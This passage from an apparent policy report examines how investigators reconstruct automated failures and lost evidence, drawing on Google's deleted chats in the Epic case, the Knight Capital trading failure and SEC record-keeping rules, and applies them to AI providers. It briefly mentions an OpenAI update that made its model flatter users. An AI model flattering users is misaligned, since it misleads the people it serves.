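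Judge James Donato held a hearing on the missing chats and issued his findings in March 2023. He found that employees used chat for substantive business as well as casual matters, although Google had defended its approach as reasonable because the use was mainly casual. He also found that Google could have turned on chat history for everyone involved but chose not to. In 2020, Google had assured him that it was taking appropriate steps to preserve evidence, without mentioning the chats. He concluded that Google had intended to deprive its opponents of the chats, a finding that Rule 37(e) requires for the harshest penalties.

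At the trial that autumn, Donato told the jurors they could, but did not have to, infer that the deleted chats would have been unfavourable to Google. The jury found for Epic on every claim in December 2023, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025. Nobody outside the jury room knows how much the inference affected the verdict, since the jurors also had weeks of testimony and the documents Google had kept.

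Two federal judges considered the same practice in the US government's antitrust cases against Google, which they decided without juries. Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, was "taken aback by the lengths" to which the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. He imposed no penalty because one would not have changed his conclusion, but he warned that a company takes a risk when it relies on employees to identify relevant evidence. Leonie Brinkema, who ruled against Google over advertising technology in April 2025, wrote that its conduct "may well be sanctionable". She also found the surviving evidence sufficient for her ruling and drew no inference from the deletions.

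How much a deletion suggests about the lost messages depends on why it happened. An investigator might start out thinking it equally likely that a team did or did not know of a danger. If teams that knew would delete their chats 60% of the time, and teams that did not know would do so 30% of the time, a deletion raises the probability that the team knew to 67%. If the software deletes everyone's chats automatically, the probability stays at 50%. The case against Google was strong because Google kept automatic deletion as the default after Epic sued, when it had a duty to change that setting.

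An adverse inference would also do little to explain a harmful output. If a chatbot company deleted its launch team's messages, a jury might infer that the team knew the filter was weak, but not what the filter's threshold was.

### What to request first

Epic's experience suggests asking about chat settings before asking for any chats. The investigator needs to know which messaging apps employees use, how long each keeps messages, who can change that setting, and when the company suspended deletion for the people involved. Counting each person's messages by week can help show whether any are missing, as when a product manager normally sends 200 a week and the company hands over only three.

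The first request about a harmful output should also cover:

- every version of the rules for the chatbot's behaviour, with comments and the names of those who approved them
- launch reviews, including unresolved objections and conditions that the product team had to meet
- risk sign-offs, meaning records in which someone accepts a known danger, with the test results that person saw
- proposals for safeguards that the company rejected, such as Meta's parental controls
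- calendars, meeting notes and summaries for the people who made the decisions

A preservation demand should name people, because a demand for "relevant staff" lets the company decide who they are. It should include assistants and note-takers, since the most informative record of a meeting may belong to someone who had no say in the decision.

### When lawyers take part in the decision

Meta's legal staff helped approve its chatbot rules, so the company might try to withhold their comments. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, or a business decision just because a lawyer joined the discussion. If an engineer emails a lawyer that a chatbot failed 12% of its child-safety tests and asks whether to launch, the email may be privileged, but the test results are not, so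 an investigator can ask the engineer about them.

Google's training encouraged employees to copy lawyers into sensitive emails and ask for their advice. The Justice Department complained that the lawyers often never replied, and Brinkema called the company's conduct a misuse of privilege. An investigator should therefore ask early for a privilege log, which lists the date, author and recipients of each withheld document. A long thread among engineers, copied to one lawyer who never replied, is a good candidate to bring to a judge, who can read it privately and decide whether it is privileged.

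Privilege also has an exception for communications that further a crime or fraud. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, DC, applied it to advice from Meta's lawyers about removing or limiting research findings on harm to teenagers. Meta called the advice routine and said nobody had destroyed any research. Under the 2010 *Akzo Nobel* judgment, messages to a company's in-house lawyers are not privileged in EU competition investigations. The European Commission would probably take the same position in a chatbot case, and could then obtain documents that an American regulator never sees.

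### Evidence from insiders

The public learned of Meta's standards through a leak, months before New Mexico obtained the company's chatbot records. An insider can save an investigator a lot of time by supplying the title of a document to request. Meta confirmed that the leaked copy was genuine. If Meta had denied this, an investigator would have needed the original file, its edit history or a second source to verify the copy.

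Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in New Mexico and again in August 2026 at a trial in Oakland. Fortune reported that he told the Oakland jurors the company took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13. He can explain how Meta made safety decisions while he worked there. But his last role at the company, as a consultant, ended in 2021, more than two years before Meta released the AI companions, so he has no first-hand knowledge of how it approved them. Contractors who labelled the chatbots' replies could be better witnesses on that point, since they would know which version of the rules they received.

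Legal protection for whistleblowers is uneven. EU whistleblower law has covered reports of AI Act violations since 2 August 2026, and it also protects contractors. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers, but mainly when they report catastrophic risks. An employee reporting that a chatbot flirts with users would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. US federal law also protects people who disclose trade secrets to the government in confidence to report a suspected violation of law.

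Insiders may bring documents they had no right to take, including legal advice to the company. If the investigating team reads that advice, the company may ask a court to exclude the evidence or remove the team from the case. A separate group of lawyers should therefore check the files first and pass on only what the investigators may use.

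## Knight Capital: how financial regulators reconstruct an automated failure

US stockbrokers must keep business messages for at least three years, along with records of their orders, trades and risk controls, whether or not anyone has sued them. A broker that deleted its employees' business chats after 24 hours, as Google did, would break the law. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a detailed account of how one broker, Knight Capital, lost more than $460 million after a software failure that lasted about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC traced the failure to old code on a single server.

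### Old code on one of eight servers

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router, SMARS, split each customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), begins its account with Power Peg, a function of the router that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

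In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. It installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working counter. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

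Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders carrying the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Going back to an earlier version is a common response to a software failure, and it worked for OpenAI with GPT-4o, but Knight's earlier version contained the fault.

These mistakes gave investigators something close to a controlled experiment. Servers with the new and old code received similar orders on the same morning, and at first only the one with the old code failed. When Knight removed the new code from the other seven, they failed too. Outsiders had no comparison this clean for Grok in July 2025. An AI company that releases updates in stages could preserve a similar comparison by logging which version answered each user.

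### The evidence for each step

The SEC rarely cites the document behind a finding, so most of the records in the last column are inferences from what it found.

| Time | What the SEC found | Records that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 to 2005 | Knight kept Power Peg, moved its counter and did not retest it | Version history of the code; test records |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician missed one server, and no written procedure required a second check | Deployment logs; files on all eight servers; written procedures |
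| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 AM | An internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" | The emails |
| After the market opened | 212 orders led to more than 4 million trades | Order and trade records from Knight and the exchanges |
| Same morning | Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account | Account records; interviews |
| During the response | Removing the new code from seven servers produced more bad orders | Deployment logs, matched to order times |

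The 97 emails are the most direct evidence of what Knight could have known in time. Orders for pre-market trading triggered them, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC treated them as a missed opportunity to fix the fault, not as proof that anyone knew about it. A court could treat unread self-harm flags on a ChatGPT account the same way. But one person could have read 97 emails before the market opened, whereas a classifier for ChatGPT might produce millions of flags a day.

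Knight decided to retire Power Peg nine years before the failure and made the untested change seven years before it. Under a three-year retention rule, Knight could lawfully have deleted the emails about both. The SEC could still describe the change, presumably because the code's history had survived. It therefore makes sense to keep a piece of software's history for as long as the software remains on a live system, and for some years afterwards. Such a history would also help investigators explain why xAI's retired instructions were still in its code when an update revived them.

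### Why the SEC did not have to prove intent

The SEC's main charge was that Knight violated the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, including erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. The SEC found that Knight had lacked the required controls since at least 14 July 2011, more than a year before the failure.

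Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but exceeding the limit did not stop the router. Its main monitoring tool relied on a person watching the screen, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

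The SEC called the violations "willful", which in US securities law means that a firm knew what it was doing, even if it didn't know it was breaking a rule. Knight's chief executive had to certify each year that the firm's controls complied. The certificate he signed in March 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was an honest mistake but still counted it as a violation.

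It also criticised Knight's response to an earlier incident. In October 2011 a trading desk mistakenly used leftover test data to generate prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The checks xAI introduced after Grok's May 2025 failure may have been too narrow in the same way.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million, accept a censure and hire an independent consultant, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight did not admit or deny the findings, so no court tested them. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reports that Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and that Knight later merged with a rival that had helped rescue it.

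A chatbot company has less to fear from its own mistakes than a broker does, because the harm from an abusive image or a dangerous conversation falls mostly on other people. This makes the case for a rule requiring controls stronger for AI than for brokers. Under such a rule, a regulator also wouldn't have to prove why a model produced an output, which is the hardest part of many AI cases. The regulator could instead show that the company had no tested filter, or that it let one employee change the live prompt alone.

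### What brokers must keep under Rule 17a-4

Rule 17a-4 specifies which records brokers must preserve, how to store them and for how long. *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), gives the text as of July 2026. Brokers must keep their daily trade records for six years, and order records and business communications for three. They must keep all of these in an easily accessible place for the first two years. The EU AI Act's postponed rules require only six months for most logs.

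Brokers that keep electronic records can choose between two kinds of tamper-evident storage. The older option, write-once storage, does not let anyone change or erase a record. Federal Register (1997) explains that the SEC wanted digital records to be as reliable and permanent as possible when it allowed optical disks. An amendment in Federal Register (2022) added a system that permits changes but keeps an audit trail. The trail must show who changed or deleted a record and when, and must make it possible to re-create the original.

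A broker must immediately provide any stored record that SEC staff request, and must keep the information needed to find it. A broker would therefore find it harder than OpenAI did to argue that its systems could not search for the relevant material. A senior manager or an outside firm must also promise in writing to supply the records if the broker does not.

The rule also requires brokers to keep their reports on unusual customer activity for 18 months, or be able to reproduce them on request. If a broker reproduces an old report on a system it has since changed, it must attach a record explaining each change that affected the result. An AI company could have the same duty when it runs a new classifier over old conversations.

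Rule 17a-4 does not expressly require brokers to keep source code or a log of software changes. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives, proposed in 2015 that automated traders keep their source code available for inspection. Firms objected that this would expose their trade secrets, and the agency withdrew the proposal in 2020.

### Following an order from firm to firm

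A customer's order may pass through several brokers and exchanges, each with its own records. On 11 July 2012, three weeks before Knight's failure, the SEC adopted a rule requiring a single database of these records, the Consolidated Audit Trail. The exchanges told the SEC that the database was not fully running until July 2024.

According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), brokers and exchanges report each time they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. A central processor uses the identifiers in these reports to link related ones into chains, and gives each chain one number. With the consolidated audit trail, the SEC could have looked up Knight's 212 parent orders and followed the child orders from each. The older "electronic blue sheets", which regulators still use, cover only completed trades and omit routing and cancellations.

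The system has cost much more than the SEC expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated annual costs of about $55.8 million, but the initial budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, and the budget for 2026 is about $156 million. The SEC has also reduced the personal data in the database. Since January 2026 the system has not had to collect customers' names, addresses or years of birth. Regulators can still follow one customer's trades through a code, but they have to request the person's identity separately.

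On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed running the database itself with money from Congress (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026). Brokers would report largely the same information under a new Rule 17a-26. The public can comment until 25 January 2027 (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026), so the existing system remains in place for now.

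The EU has no equivalent database of every order, but since January 2018 it has required high-frequency trading firms to keep time-sequenced records of all their orders, including cancellations, and give them to regulators on request. Order records also include a code for the algorithm responsible. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that use trading algorithms to record when each material software change was made, who made it, who approved it and what it was. xAI did not give these details in its public account of the May edit.

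Even so, a change log might not have revealed Knight's fault. It would have shown that Knight had approved the new code, and the algorithm code would probably have been the same for all eight servers. Only a record of what each server was running would have shown the difference.

| Rules | Records | Minimum period | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Rule 17a-4 | Daily trade records and ledgers | Six years | In force |
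| US Rule 17a-4 | Orders and business communications | Three years | In force |
| US Rule 17a-4 | Compliance and procedures manuals, with revisions | Three years after the firm stops using them | In force |
| US Rule 17a-4 | Minute books and founding documents | Life of the firm and any successor | In force |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Linked history of each order | Three years | In force; the SEC proposes to take over |
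| EU algorithmic-trading rules | High-frequency firms' orders | Five years | In force |

RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) reports that in March the SEC allowed the operators of the Consolidated Audit Trail to delete data older than three years.

Investigators also need accurate clocks to put events at different firms in order. The SEC's proposal would require most brokers to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time and to retain synchronisation logs for at least three years. Knight's router was generating about 1,500 trades a second, so if two firms' clocks were each wrong by 50 milliseconds in opposite directions, about 150 of those trades could appear on the wrong side of an event at the other firm. The EU's 2017 standard limited the error to 100 microseconds for high-frequency traders, so two such clocks would differ by less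 than the average time between Knight's trades.

### Penalties for unrecorded messages

Retention rules don't help if employees discuss business where their firm cannot record it. In December 2021 JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $200 million over staff messages on WhatsApp and other unapproved apps, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. This began a long campaign against "off-channel" communications. Finance Magnates reports that the SEC has brought 95 actions and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties since the 2022 fiscal year. The average of about $24 million per action is twice what Knight paid, although penalties against the largest banks probably raise it.

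In August 2024, 26 firms admitted the facts and agreed to pay a combined $392.75 million, according to Seward & Kissel (2024). Three that had reported themselves received reduced penalties of $1.6 million to $5.5 million. MirrorWeb, which sells message-archiving software, reports that the last round of settlements came in January 2025, when twelve firms agreed to pay $63 million. Sixteen firms asked for relief from earlier settlements that April, but the SEC refused.

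A broker commits a violation by failing to keep a business message, so the SEC did not have to prove what the missing messages contained or that anyone had meant to hide them. In Epic's case against Google, by contrast, the jury instruction depended on a finding of intent. A penalty does not restore the messages, which regulators argue are often impossible to recover, according to Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul*.

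Enforcement policy changed under Paul Atkins, who became SEC chairman in April 2025. A year later, the agency specifically criticized the 95 actions when it published its enforcement results. Atkins said the SEC had moved away from approaches that put volume and record penalties ahead of protecting investors. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the new policy as "quality over quantity".

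Firms still have the same duty to keep the messages. The law firm Milbank reports that a court let one off-channel case proceed because "as of now, the rules say what they say". Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the campaign led firms to improve their record-keeping. Those improvements may last, but a firm deciding today whether to pay for better archiving has less reason to fear a large fine.

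### Which rules could work for AI providers

Knight's code was much easier to investigate than a language model. Given the same order and settings, Power Peg would normally do the same thing every time, and a programmer could see in the code that the counter was missing. A rerun could not reproduce the exact trades, because they also depended on what other traders did. A chatbot's answers to the same prompt usually vary because the model picks words partly at random, and nobody can simply read the cause of an answer from the model's weights.

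However, much of an AI system is ordinary software, such as the code that assembles prompts and applies classifier thresholds. Grok's failure in July 2025 closely resembled Knight's, since an update revived something the company had retired. Good deployment records could explain most of that failure. They would be less useful for the OpenAI update that made its model flatter users, which came from changes in training.

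Trading records also have a standard format. An order specifies a security, a quantity, a price and whether to buy or sell, so a program can check whether 4 million trades match 212 orders. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is prohibited can require human judgement, but regulators could still standardise the information recorded with the answer, including the time, model version, classifier scores and action taken. When one company's app uses another company's model, a shared request number could link the two companies' records.

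Privacy would be a bigger obstacle to a central database of chats than the number of records. The Consolidated Audit Trail, the central database of trading records, received 154 trillion events in 2024, about 170 times the number of messages ChatGPT would receive in a year at its mid-2025 rate. But a database of chats would be far more intrusive, and Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, called even the trading database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". It would be safer for AI companies to keep their own logs and give regulators the linked records for a particular incident.

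Broker licensing is harder to copy for AI. US brokers must register with the SEC and generally have to join an industry body that also supervises them. Examiners can ask for records without suspecting a violation, and a broker that refuses puts its business at risk. AI providers generally do not need a licence, and a regulator may not learn how a company stores its logs until something has gone wrong.

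| Financial rule | How an AI regulator could use it | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Software change log | Record who changed and approved each prompt, classifier configuration and model version | Very little, though the log should also show what each server was running |
| Synchronised clocks | Match changes to the outputs that followed | Nothing; an error of up to a second would usually be acceptable |
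| Write-once storage | Preserve change logs, test results and moderation decisions | Users' chats would need separate storage that allows deletion |
| Named responsible officer | Make a senior manager answerable for safeguards and records | The law would have to specify which safeguards |
| Linked order records | Follow a request through several companies' systems | A common log format, without a central database of chats |
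| Immediate access for regulators | Obtain logs before they expire | Registration or a similar duty, and examiners who know the systems |

Write-once storage needs the most care because users may have a legal right to have their chats erased. A company could encrypt each user's text with a separate key and destroy the key when it has to delete the text. The log would still show that an exchange took place and which model version answered, but an investigator could no longer read the text. A preservation order would therefore have to cover the keys as well as the files.

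Knight's experience suggests that a signature is weak evidence of compliance. Its chief executive had received a report signed by eight senior employees, all of whom believed that Knight complied with the rule. An AI executive's certificate would be more useful if it had to list each safeguard with the date and result of its latest test, because an investigator could check those entries against the company's records.
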